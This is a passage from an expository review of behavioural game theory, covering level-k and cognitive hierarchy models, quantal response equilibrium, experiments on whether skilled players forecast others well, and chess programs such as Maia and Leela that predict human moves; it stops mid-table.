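Estimates of τ vary enough to make such mistakes likely. Across 24 sets of beauty contest data, Camerer and colleagues estimate an average τ of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Their estimates are 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for Nagel's two-thirds players, 3.0 for newspaper readers and 3.7 for game theorists, though these numbers may not measure ability. For 60 other games, the median is 1.55, and they recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose value. But when James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown fitted the same model to 142 two-player games in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, they got a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. A τ of 0.55 would mean that more than half of players don't reason about others.

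Experiments with a market-entry game give some reason to prefer the cognitive hierarchy's beliefs. Each player in a large group decides whether to enter a market that has room for only a certain share of the group. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, while staying out always earns 0.5. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic" when people play this game. The share who enter rises smoothly with the room available and stays close to it, even though the players can't communicate.

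The cognitive hierarchy can explain this. Suppose the market has room for 30% of the players and τ is 1.5. Half of the step-0 players enter at random. Step-1 players expect half of everyone to enter, so they stay out. Step-2 players expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Players at higher steps expect the market to be too full and stay out. In total, about 36% enter. By the same reasoning, about 64% enter when there is room for 70%. Each step partly corrects the imbalance left by the steps below, so the result is close to equilibrium even though many players forecast wrongly.

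Level-k beliefs don't give this result. Whenever there is room for fewer than half of the players, level 1 stays out, level 2 expects an empty market and enters, level 3 expects everyone to enter and stays out, and so on. With the same Poisson shares, about 41% of players enter whether there is room for 10% or 40%, and that percentage jumps when there is room for half.

But the cognitive hierarchy model also makes some bad predictions. In a two-player beauty contest, the lower number always wins, so the model predicts that every player who takes at least one step of reasoning will pick zero. With τ = 1.5, that would be 78% of players, far more than the share who do in experiments.

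### Noisy players with accurate forecasts

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a rival explanation of human play in 1995, called *quantal response equilibrium*. In this account, players forecast each other correctly but respond noisily, making cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the player chooses it with probability

exp[λu(a)] / Σ exp[λu(b)],

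where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choices approach a best response. In equilibrium, each player's forecast matches the noisy choices that the others really make.

In the station example, where the other person goes north 70% of the time, a player with λ = 5 who forecasts this correctly goes north 88% of the time. The other 12% of the time, they go south and lose an average of 0.4. This is all response loss, since their forecast is correct. By contrast, players above the bottom level in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models have only forecast losses.

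In quantal response equilibrium, therefore, players who play better need not predict better. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs. In one version, all players share the same correct forecast, so better players respond to it better but do not predict better. In another version, which includes the cognitive hierarchy as a special case, players underestimate how sharply others respond. Their experiments found evidence of this in some games.

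A game from an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta shows how we can sometimes use players' choices to tell a wrong forecast from a noisy response. Camerer and colleagues use it as a typical case. The row player has four options and the column player has two. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Row player's choice | Column picks Left | Column picks Right | Share of row players |
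|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 45, 66 | 82, 31 | 92% |
| Upper middle | 22, 14 | 57, 55 | 0% |
| Lower middle | 30, 42 | 28, 37 | 0% |
| Bottom | 15, 60 | 61, 88 | 8% |

Top dominates the row player's other options, and 92% of row players chose it. A column player who predicted this would pick Left. But 36% of column players picked Right, and they earned about 30 points less on average than they would have with Left. Right is the better option against a row player who chooses at random, averaging 52.75 points to Left's 45.5. So these column players chose as a step-1 player would, and the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 45% will do so.

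Noise alone doesn't explain this well. Row players who made a mistake lost about as much, between 24 and 29 points, but only 8% of them made one. If λ is set so that 92% of row players with accurate forecasts choose Top, only about 2% of column players with accurate forecasts should pick Right. Only the column players needed a forecast, which suggests that many of them forecast badly.

### Predicting new games

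A flexible model can fit almost anything, so a good fit to games that people have already played can be misleading. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fitted each model on nine tenths of their 142 games and tested it on the rest, then repeated the procedure with different games held out. The data were 13,863 choices from ten earlier experiments.

In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, so the researchers had to assume that players sometimes choose at random before they could include equilibrium in the comparison. Even with that assumption, the equilibrium forecasts were worse than those of every behavioural model on eight of the ten data sets. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy were about equally accurate on most sets, so the data on choices hardly distinguish between them, even though the two models imply opposite things about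 who forecasts best.

Quantal response equilibrium predicted play better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy models on some data sets and worse on others. A model that combines limited depth with noisy responses, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, predicted best on the combined data. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found that a simpler combination, a cognitive hierarchy with noisy responses, predicted even better. People probably both misjudge others and respond imperfectly to their own forecasts.

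Better forecasts would also have earned the participants money. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more a player would have earned than the participants did in five sets of games by choosing the best response to a model's forecast. For each set, they estimated τ from the other four. A player using the cognitive hierarchy model would have made between 17% and 71% of the gain available from a perfect forecast. A player using equilibrium forecasts would have made at most 39%, and in one set of games with mixed equilibria would have earned slightly less than the participants did.

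The hierarchies also depend heavily on how level-0 players behave, since every higher level responds to them directly or indirectly. Assuming that level-0 players choose at random is convenient, but people who ignore their opponents might still go for the biggest payoff, avoid the worst one, or look for an outcome that is fair to both sides. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, found that rules like these improved the predictions of every iterative model they considered.

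GameNet, a neural network from 2016, goes further by learning level-0 behaviour from data, and it predicts human play very well. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proves that GameNet's supposedly non-strategic part can predict what an opponent who chases the biggest payoff would do and respond to it. That makes it hard to tell how much of GameNet's success comes from level-0 behaviour and how much from strategic reasoning.

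The researchers built a replacement that can't reason strategically. For each outcome of a game, it first reduces the two players' payoffs to a single number, such as their sum or difference. It can apply several such rules and average their predictions, but it can't combine the rules' numbers before making a prediction. A player needs the opponent's payoffs to forecast the opponent's move and their own payoffs to respond to that forecast, so this restriction prevents the replacement from doing both.

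The test covered 366 games with 26,553 choices. ElementaryNet alone predicted these choices worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy responses and only two parameters. With one level of strategic reasoning added, it predicted as well as GameNet. People's choices in these games therefore reflect some reasoning about others, and modeling one step of it was enough to predict them well. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, possibly because the larger models overfitted the data.

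Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran a much larger experiment to find out what the standard models miss. They generated 2,416 games in which each player has two options, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each participant played 20 different games against changing opponents and got no feedback until the end. They then trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each option, and used it as the benchmark on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%.

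| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with noisy responses and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise that varies between games | 96% |
| Depth and noise both vary between games | 97% |

Most of the improvement over equilibrium comes from assuming that people reason only a few steps and choose with some randomness. Most of the rest comes from letting the amount of randomness vary by game. In some games, a small difference in expected payoff strongly affects what people choose, while in others it matters much less.

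To find out why, Zhu and colleagues looked for game features that were associated with noisier play. These included how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires, how difficult the trade-offs between options are, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. They combined these features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. In games that scored higher on the index, people took longer to choose (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain that they had chosen well (0.24).

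The models with varying noise have one setting for how noisily people respond and another for how noisy they think their opponents are. Letting people's own noise vary between games improved predictions more than letting their beliefs about opponents' noise vary. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the game affects people's ability to choose a good response more than their ability to work out what others will do. But they inferred both settings from participants' choices, without asking participants what they expected their opponents to do.

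## Whether better human players forecast others better

Few experiments measure both how people play and what they forecast. Many more record only choices and use them to assign each person a level, so what they show about forecasting depends on what that level measures. Inferring people's expectations from their choices also requires assuming how expectations lead to choices, which makes it hard to test whether better players have more accurate expectations.

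### What a person's level measures

If a level reflected a lasting skill, people would keep roughly the same one from game to game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who each played ten games without feedback. Four were "undercutting games". In the simplest, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking a number exactly one lower than theirs, or by picking 4 when the other picks higher than 4. Level 1 players pick 4, level 2 players pick 3, level 3 players pick 2, and in equilibrium both players pick 1, so a single choice identifies a player's level. The other six were guessing games, in which each player has their own range of numbers and multiplier, and earns more the closer their number is to their multiplier times the other player's number.

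A person had the same level in two undercutting games 57.6% of the time, compared with 26.3% if levels were random. For two guessing games, the figures were 34.7% and 31.1%. Levels in one family of games did not predict levels in the other. If Anne had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, she was slightly more likely to rank below him than above him in the guessing games.

Players at higher levels didn't always earn more either. Level 2 players earned the most, because level 1 players were so common. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People with higher scores earned more, but their levels were not consistently higher.

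The level-k model may be a poor description of how people played the guessing games. Only 14% of choices exactly matched the model's prediction for any level, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with the same kind of game. Participants in the earlier experiment had longer instructions and first had to pass a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues think this may have prompted those participants to reason in levels.

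Even a stable level doesn't show why a person stopped there. Someone at level 2 may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but doubt that other people will. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, separates the two explanations by changing the order of moves. Suppose Ann's best choice depends on what Bob does, Bob's depends on what Charlie does, and Charlie has one option that is best whatever happens. If all three choose at once, Ann has to trust Bob to work out what Charlie will do. If Bob sees Charlie's choice before choosing, Ann only has to trust Bob to respond sensibly to it. If she still chooses wrongly, she probably can't follow the reasoning, but if she now chooses correctly, she could follow it all along and didn't trust Bob to.

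Jin ran four-player versions of these games and analysed the choices of 179 people. Of the 89 who behaved as level 2 or level 3 when everyone moved at once, 41 had reached the limit of their ability, 36 had stopped reasoning further because of what they believed about others, and 12 fitted neither description. Among those at level 2, people limited by their beliefs did much better on the Cognitive Reflection Test than those limited by ability. Two players at the same level can therefore make the same choices but differ a good deal in how well they reason.

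*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) examines why people's choices often depart from common belief in rationality. Under this standard assumption, every player chooses a best response, believes that the others do too, believes that the others believe this, and so on. The usual explanation for the departures is that such chains of thought are too hard. In the experiment, 295 students played two versions of a four-player game in each of the four positions. The first player had a dominant option in both versions, but its label differed between them. The other players' payoffs were the same in both.

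The second player's best choice depends on what the first player does. If they think the first player ignores the payoffs, they have no reason to choose differently in the two versions of the game. If they are certain that the first player is rational, they should make one specific pair of choices. Some people changed their choice between versions but didn't make that pair. They seem to have thought that the first player had some method, without being sure it was rational. These people can reason about what others are thinking, so a lack of that ability doesn't explain why they depart from the theory.

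Of the 267 people who could be classified from their choices, 159 (60%) showed this sort of gap somewhere in the chain. The true share is probably higher, because the method assigns each person as much belief in others' rationality as their choices allow. Most people's choices fitted a model in which they expect others either to be rational or to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the option with the largest possible payoff.

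Doubting others' rationality also seems to have raised earnings. Among people who reasoned about all the other players' methods, those with doubts earned an average of £14.61 against the actual choices of the whole group. The 44 who reasoned as if everyone was rational earned £13.31, the lowest average of any group in the study. Their choices were closest to the theoretical solution, but they assumed a kind of reasoning that most players didn't use.

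The two studies define ability differently, so their findings are compatible. Jin defines it as being able to find the best response at each step, and Friedenberg and Kneeland define it as being able to think about what others think. Both show that a low level can come from a realistic view of other people, so someone looking for good forecasters can't just pick the people with the highest levels.

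### Asking players what they expect

The most direct test is the experiment described at the start. In it, 80 students in Berlin played the two-thirds game alone, then in pairs, and then forecast the choices of everyone else in the room. Players earned more the closer they got to two thirds of the average, so the best reply in the two-player game was half the other person's number.

The 25 people who solved the solo game placed more of their forecasting tokens correctly (p = 0.001), and their average forecast was closer to the true average (p = 0.03). Across the whole group, people who earned more in the solo game also tended to place more tokens correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. They also tended to make smaller errors in their average forecast (a correlation of −0.47) and to make choices closer to the best reply to their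 own forecast (−0.53).

These correlations are fairly strong for an experiment of this kind. The payment per token was not a proper scoring rule, because the researchers thought one would be too complicated for this task. A bigger problem is that the solvers were forecasting a group that contained many people like themselves.

After the solo game, half the participants picked zero in the two-player game, and the average pick was 13.5. In a separate group of 80 people who played the two-player game without playing the solo game first, only 29% picked zero, and the average pick was 27.8. If two forecasters each assume that everybody else will pick the same number they do, the one who picks zero will predict zero and the one who picks 30 will predict 30.

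| Forecaster's own pick | Error for the group that had practised | Error for the group that had not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 2.2 |

Neither forecaster knows anything about other people, but the one who picks zero looks slightly better in the first group and is far worse in the second. Nearly all the solvers picked zero, so the same effect may explain part of their advantage.

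As a partial check on this, 40 participants also forecast the choices of people who had not played the solo game. They forecast an average of about 26 for that group and about 23 for people in their own session. They were right to expect higher numbers from less experienced players, but the true difference was 14. Solvers who changed their forecasts generally moved them in the right direction, but solvers' changes did not differ significantly from other participants', so there is only weak evidence that solvers understood the two groups better.

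*Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) reports forecasts from a larger group in a richer game. At Purdue University, 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each game, they chose one of ten strategies to play for them, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also forecast how common each strategy would be, and the researchers paid them for these forecasts under a proper scoring rule.

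Participants who chose the same strategy often made different forecasts. For example, two participants chose to always defect. One forecast that everyone else would do the same, while the other expected half of the group to always defect and the rest to cooperate at first and punish each defection twice. Gill and Rosokha classify the first person as level 2, but the second person's forecast fits neither level 1 nor level 2.

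In the study, level-1 players expect all ten strategies to be about equally common, and level-2 players expect others to choose strategies that would suit level 1. Among people who fitted only one of these levels, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2. Experience mattered more, as people were 22 percentage points more likely to be level 2 in the last game than in the first.

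A level-2 forecast isn't necessarily accurate, though. The only result Gill and Rosokha report on accuracy is that cognitive ability "modestly predicts" it in the final game. By then, participants had watched 24 earlier games, so the abler ones may have learned more from those games rather than started with a better idea of other people.

### Forecasts that players do not use

A good forecast only helps a player who acts on it. In a 2008 paper, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker compared people's choices with their stated beliefs and found that the choices were often not best responses to those beliefs. Jin describes most of the choices as one step below the beliefs. For instance, someone might forecast that their opponent will choose like a level-1 player, then make a level-1 choice themselves instead of responding to that forecast.

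People may forecast others better than the level of reasoning in their choices suggests. A researcher who saw only those choices would conclude that they expected a random opponent. It may also be that people don't fully form an expectation until somebody asks for one, or that they report their beliefs inaccurately. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's model, a single underlying belief is behind both the choice and the report, and people make errors when they report it.

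Other experiments have found closer agreement between people's choices and their stated beliefs. Jin cites two in which most people chose best responses to their beliefs, and a third in which 66% of choices matched. In Gill and Rosokha's first game, only about a quarter of participants chose the exact best response to their forecast, but about half chose a strategy that would earn at least 95% as much. Many of the mismatches would therefore reduce earnings only slightly, as we would expect if people responded noisily to payoffs.

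This gap between belief and action, which also appears in language models, weakens the link between playing and forecasting.

### Adjusting to different opponents

Someone who understands other players, and isn't just lucky in the group they are forecasting, should expect different opponents to play differently. Gill and Prowse (2014) tested this in *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium* with 780 students at the University of Arizona. Each student took a 60-question test of abstract reasoning, then played ten rounds of the beauty contest in a fixed group of three, with a target of 70% of the average. The instructions told them whether each group member had scored in the top or bottom half on the test.

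In the first round, ability made no visible difference. The abler half picked 42.9 on average and the other half 43.6, and in mixed groups the two halves earned about the same. But the abler players in these groups earned 27 cents a round more than the others over the first five rounds and 44 cents more over the last five, for a total advantage of $3.56. Their average picks were hardly different, so they earned more because their picks were better suited to each round.

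Gill and Prowse then estimated people's levels, treating someone who copies the previous round's average as level 0.

| | Opponents all of the same ability | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Abler players | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Less able players | 1.63 | 1.52 |

More able players faced stronger opponents in same-ability groups than in mixed groups, and they reasoned about 0.21 levels further there. Less able players faced stronger opponents in the mixed groups, but they didn't reason any further there. They reasoned slightly less far, though the difference is within the margin of error. This failure to adjust cost them money. Less able players earned $5.75 less than they would have with the best level of reasoning when they played each other, and $7.75 less in mixed groups.

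The experiment didn't collect any forecasts, so it doesn't show directly whether abler people forecast better. Reasoning at level 3 or 4 earned the most in every type of group, and almost everyone reasoned at a lower level. A player who moved up a level would therefore have tended to earn more, even without a better idea of what their particular opponents would do.

Georganas and colleagues got a different result. Their participants also played each game against the person with the highest combined score on several tests and the person with the lowest. Some chose differently against the stronger opponent, but neither their own test scores nor their levels predicted who would. This may be because they got no feedback, while Gill and Prowse's participants saw their opponents' choices after every round. Ability also made no difference in Gill and Prowse's first round, before participants had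 seen any choices to learn from. Together with Gill and Rosokha's finding about the last game, this suggests that ability may help people learn from opponents' behaviour more than it helps them guess it in advance.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether chess players play the centipede game differently from students. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game. Whoever has the last turn should take the larger share, so the other player should take it one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to taking it on the first turn. In 2009, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that chess players facing each other played differently from students facing each other, and that behaviour also depended on whether the opponent was a chess player or a student. As Gill and Prowse note, Steven Levitt,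 John List and Sally Sadoff failed to replicate the difference between chess players and students in 2011.

Levitt, List and Sadoff found that their chess players almost never took the pot on the first turn of the centipede game. Many of the same people could reason backwards well in a counting race, which has a winning method that works against any opponent. Their performance in the race had no systematic relation to how they played the centipede game. This makes sense if passing depends on what a player expects the other to do. A player who expects the other to pass can earn more by passing too, so taking the pot immediately may reflect good reasoning, a poor forecast, or both.

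Skilled players can also misjudge an unfamiliar type of opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 12 of the 72 participants qualified as strong reasoners. They had picked zero in a two-player beauty contest, where it can never lose, had found the best replies to numbers the researchers showed them, and had chosen consistently with their own forecasts. More participants picked zero against two language models than against two people, and the strong reasoners accounted for most of the difference. Participants who picked zero said they expected the models to reason well or, in some cases, to cooperate. But both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50.

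The mistake didn't reduce players' earnings. When one person picks zero and two models pick 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. The person would have won with any number below 50. Had the researchers looked only at earnings, they would have seen strong reasoners winning and might have concluded that those players understood the models.

### Projection and the curse of knowledge

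The forecasters who expected everyone to choose as they did were *projecting*, which means using one's own thoughts or choices as a guide to other people's. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they had.

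Someone who knows nothing else about a group can reasonably project, treating their own choice as a sample of one. But projection works best for typical people, and very good players are usually not typical. If they project as much as everybody else, they will forecast ordinary players worse than typical players do.

A related problem is that experts find it hard to ignore what they know when predicting people who don't know it. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the *curse of knowledge* in 1989. In their experiments, people who knew certain companies' actual earnings predicted the estimates of people who didn't. Their predictions were biased towards the true figures, even though this cost them money. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

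Skill, like information, can make people worse at predicting others. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a task on a mobile phone. The most experienced people predicted worst because they underestimated how much trouble the novices would have, and techniques meant to correct this bias did little to help them. People with intermediate experience may predict novices better, since they know the task but haven't forgotten what makes it hard.

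The same thing can happen in games. Most of the *Spektrum* readers who knew the full solution to the beauty contest didn't allow enough for less thorough opponents. Readers who first tried the game on other people had seen beginners play, so they didn't have to imagine how a beginner would think.

Even expertise in human behaviour may not help much in predicting it. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 treatments, such as payments and appeals. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more closely related research did not forecast better than the rest. As a group, the experts came closer to the true results than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, so averaging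 helped far more than choosing the most senior expert.

This is only indirect evidence about games, because the people typing were not playing against anyone, and a chess player's expertise differs from that of a professor who studies incentives. But if any kind of expertise helps in predicting people, it would presumably be expertise in how they behave.

### Reading people as a separate skill

If playing and forecasting draw on different skills, someone can be good at one but not the other. *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Eduardo Fe and co-authors that finding a best response in undercutting games mainly takes cognitive ability, while forming beliefs about opponents mainly takes *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and intend.

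Georganas and colleagues found some evidence of this. They showed participants photographs of people's eyes and asked which emotion each expressed. In the undercutting games, people at levels 0 and 1 did worse on this test than people at level 2 or those who played the equilibrium. Scores on an IQ quiz and a memory test did not differ between levels. But scores on the eye test had no relation to levels in the guessing games. The researchers also compared five tests with levels in two families of games, so one or two apparent links could easily arise by chance.

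Antoine Bruguier, Steven Quartz and Peter Bossaerts used the same eye test to study financial markets, and found that people who did well on it were also better at telling whether a trader with inside information was influencing prices. An insider's trades reveal what the insider knows, so other traders can benefit from reading intentions as well as from calculating. This finding links two ways of reading people, but doesn't show that people who read others well also choose strategies well.

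Gill and colleagues tried to separate reasoning from a more practical kind of judgment. They had 141 students play a repeated beauty contest in groups of three and then take two tests. One measured abstract reasoning. In the other, students judged which responses to difficult situations at work would be most effective. The two scores correlated at only 0.34, so the tests measured partly different things.

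People who did better on the test of abstract reasoning or the test of judgment tended to have higher levels, although the effect of judgment was about half as large. People with better abstract reasoning picked zero more often, while those with better judgment picked it less often and were slower to switch to it when a group's average fell towards zero.

In this game, zero often loses while the other players are still learning, so choosing a higher number can be sensible. The people with better judgment may have realised that their opponents wouldn't get to zero as quickly as the game's logic implies, or they may just have been more cautious. We can't tell which without their forecasts.

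### What correlations across people can show about cause

If better players do forecast better, learning to play well may have taught them what to expect of others. Or they may be quicker, more careful or more interested in the experiment, and so do better at everything in it. The study of judgment shows how much such general differences can matter. When Gill and colleagues included both test scores in the same analysis, the link between abstract reasoning and level stayed about as strong as before, while the link between judgment and level shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect of judgment probably came from the reasoning ability that helps with both tests.

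In most games, forecasting others well also raises a player's payoff, so a study that measures competence by payoffs will find some correlation even if playing skill doesn't improve forecasts. The Berlin experiment avoids this problem by measuring understanding in the solo game. But it doesn't rule out a common cause, since someone who reads the instructions carefully will probably do better in both the solo game and the forecasting task.

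A follow-up study could give stronger evidence by randomly choosing who practises the solo game, then asking everyone to forecast how the same separate group of beginners will play. The Berlin researchers already had most of what this requires, because practice at the solo game seems to have changed how people played. If understanding the game improves forecasts, people who practised should predict the beginners more accurately than people who didn't. If they mainly project what they have learned onto others, their forecasts should be too low and less accurate than those of people who never practised.

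## Chess programs: playing strength and the prediction of human moves

Chess offers a much wider range of skill than any group of students, and many more decisions to test predictions on. The best programs have played better than any person since about 2005, and researchers can weaken them or stop their training early. People played more than a billion games online in 2019. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its players' games, including every move and the time spent on it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used these records to test how well chess programs predict people's moves.

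Lichess gives each player a rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. Someone rated 200 points above their opponent can expect to win about 75% of the time. When the study came out, the average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so a program can play it well without predicting what its opponent will do. If stronger programs still predict people better, that is a by-product of finding good moves.

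### Whether stronger engines predict better

The researchers gave each program positions from games between people and measured its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which it chose the move the person had played. They used nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

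A typical position has at least 20 legal moves, so random guesses would rarely match the move a person played. But even the best possible forecaster would score well below 100%, because equally skilled people choose different moves in the same position, and the same person may not choose the same move twice.

The researchers tested two engines, which are programs built to win. Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves and, at the time, scored the resulting positions using rules written by experts. The researchers made 15 versions of different strength by limiting how many moves ahead it could look. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. For this engine, they got weaker and stronger versions by stopping its training at different points. They compared both engines with their own program, Maia, which uses the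 same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. The table shows each version's accuracy for the rating band it predicted best.

| Stockfish: search depth | Accuracy | Leela: internal rating | Accuracy | Maia: rating of training games | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% | 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 | 50.8% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 1600 | 31.4% | 1300 | 51.8% |
| 9 | 39.8% | 2200 | 37.1% | 1500 | 52.2% |
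| 11 | 40.6% | 2700 | 40.2% | 1700 | 52.7% |
| 15 | 41.1% | 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 | 52.9% |

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves across all the rating bands. An engine's prediction is the move it would play itself, so its accuracy depends on how often people play the same move. This resembles a skilled player expecting everyone else to choose as they would.

Some of the results suggest that stronger programs predict human moves better. Among the Stockfish versions, the one that searched deepest predicted best, even for most weak players. Leela's accuracy rose from 26% to 46% as it grew stronger. Since its versions come from different stages of self-play, this is fairly direct evidence that training a system to play better can improve its predictions. But Leela starts out moving at random, and its weakest versions still play almost randomly. They often give pieces away, which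 people at every level try to avoid, so learning to play even moderately well would bring them closer to human play.

The Stockfish results suggest that playing better eventually stops improving prediction. Depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but predicted human moves about equally well. Depths 11 and 15 chose the same move in only 69% of positions. The deeper search therefore changed many of Stockfish's moves, but the new moves matched human play hardly more often than the old ones. Depth 1 even predicted better than depth 5.

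No engine was especially good at predicting players of one strength, either. Every Stockfish version in the table was most accurate for players rated 1900, although a weak engine should predict weak players better than strong ones if it makes the same mistakes they do. The Leela version rated 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Weakened engines make different mistakes from people. Stockfish's setting for reducing its strength compares several moves after a shallow search, then adds a random bias that can favour a worse one (*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, 2026). A beginner who loses a piece, by contrast, has often overlooked something specific, such as an attack from the far side of the board.

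Playing strength helped less in later tests. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, report average accuracies of 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0% for Leela versions rated 1500, 2200 and 3200. In the 2020 study, the version rated 2200 never got above 37.1%, so the two teams probably used different networks or settings. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, found that BT4, a modern Leela network, matched 43% of human moves on the 2020 test positions when run without search. A smaller Leela network matched people better.

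### Training on human games

Maia predicted human moves better because it learned from human games. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play with 12 million games of self-play. So a similar network can become either a superhuman player or a much better predictor of human moves, depending on whose games it learns from.

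Every version of Maia predicted the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 better than any version of Stockfish or Leela did. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it had learned from. Maia's lead over Leela was about as large in positions with one clearly best move as in those with several good ones. Maia also almost always predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

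Giving Maia the last six moves by each player raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by about 3 percentage points. People make plans and try to carry them out, so their earlier moves can help predict their next one. A program looking for the best move could mostly ignore those earlier moves, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position.

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. This suggests that people adjust their moves only slightly to their opponent's strength.

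Allie, another program trained on human games, came out the same year. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games to predict people's moves, their thinking time and the winner. Siu and Istead tested it alongside the others on all 11.3 million positions from the 2020 study. They also measured the average probability each program gave to the move actually played, which reflects how confident its forecasts were.

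| Program | Learned from | Accuracy | Average probability of the move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (BT4) | Engine games | 43.1% | 32.0% |
| Maia | Human games | 51.2% | 38.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human games | 53.0% | 41.7% |
| Allie | Human games | 57.2% | 44.8% |

Leela comes last on both measures, but knowing how to play well may make it easier to learn how people play. Siu and Istead kept BT4's network fixed and added a second branch, which they trained on human games. The combined program, UniMaia, predicted human moves more accurately than Maia-2 after training on about 67 million positions, compared with Maia-2's 9.15 billion. Early versions trained on fewer than 200,000 positions predicted about 53% of the human moves in a sample of the 2020 positions, while BT4 alone matched 43%.

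Leela's network seems to have already contained much of the information needed to predict human moves, and mainly had to learn which moves people prefer. However, UniMaia also includes a language model trained on chess games and commentary, which may account for some of the improvement. Attaching the same branch to an untrained network would show how much Leela's training contributes.

### When looking ahead improves a forecast

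Chess engines get much of their strength from search, the exploration of possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Suppose a player can capture a pawn but would lose a knight four moves later as a result. A program that searches will find the loss and reject the capture, which improves its prediction only if the player also notices the loss.

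Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a way to search without losing touch with human play. Their method starts from Maia's forecast and lets the search change it, but at a cost that grows with the size of the change. If τ(a) is the probability Maia gives to move a, and Q(a) is the search's estimate of how good the move is, the method approximately chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

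Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a)/π(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from τ. The number λ sets how closely the result follows human play. When λ is very large, the result is essentially Maia's forecast, and as λ approaches zero, it becomes the move the search rates highest.

Suppose Maia gives the pawn capture a 70% probability and a quiet retreat 30%. The search scores the capture 0.4 and the retreat 0.6, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. The new forecast is 65% for the capture and 35% for the retreat with λ = 1, and 29% and 71% with λ = 0.1. The retreat is more likely than the capture when λ is below 0.25.

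Jacob and colleagues tried several anchor strengths, exploring 50 continuations for each move. They also tested the method on the board game Go, with a network trained on professional games.

| Players predicted | No search | Search with the best anchor | Search with the weakest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
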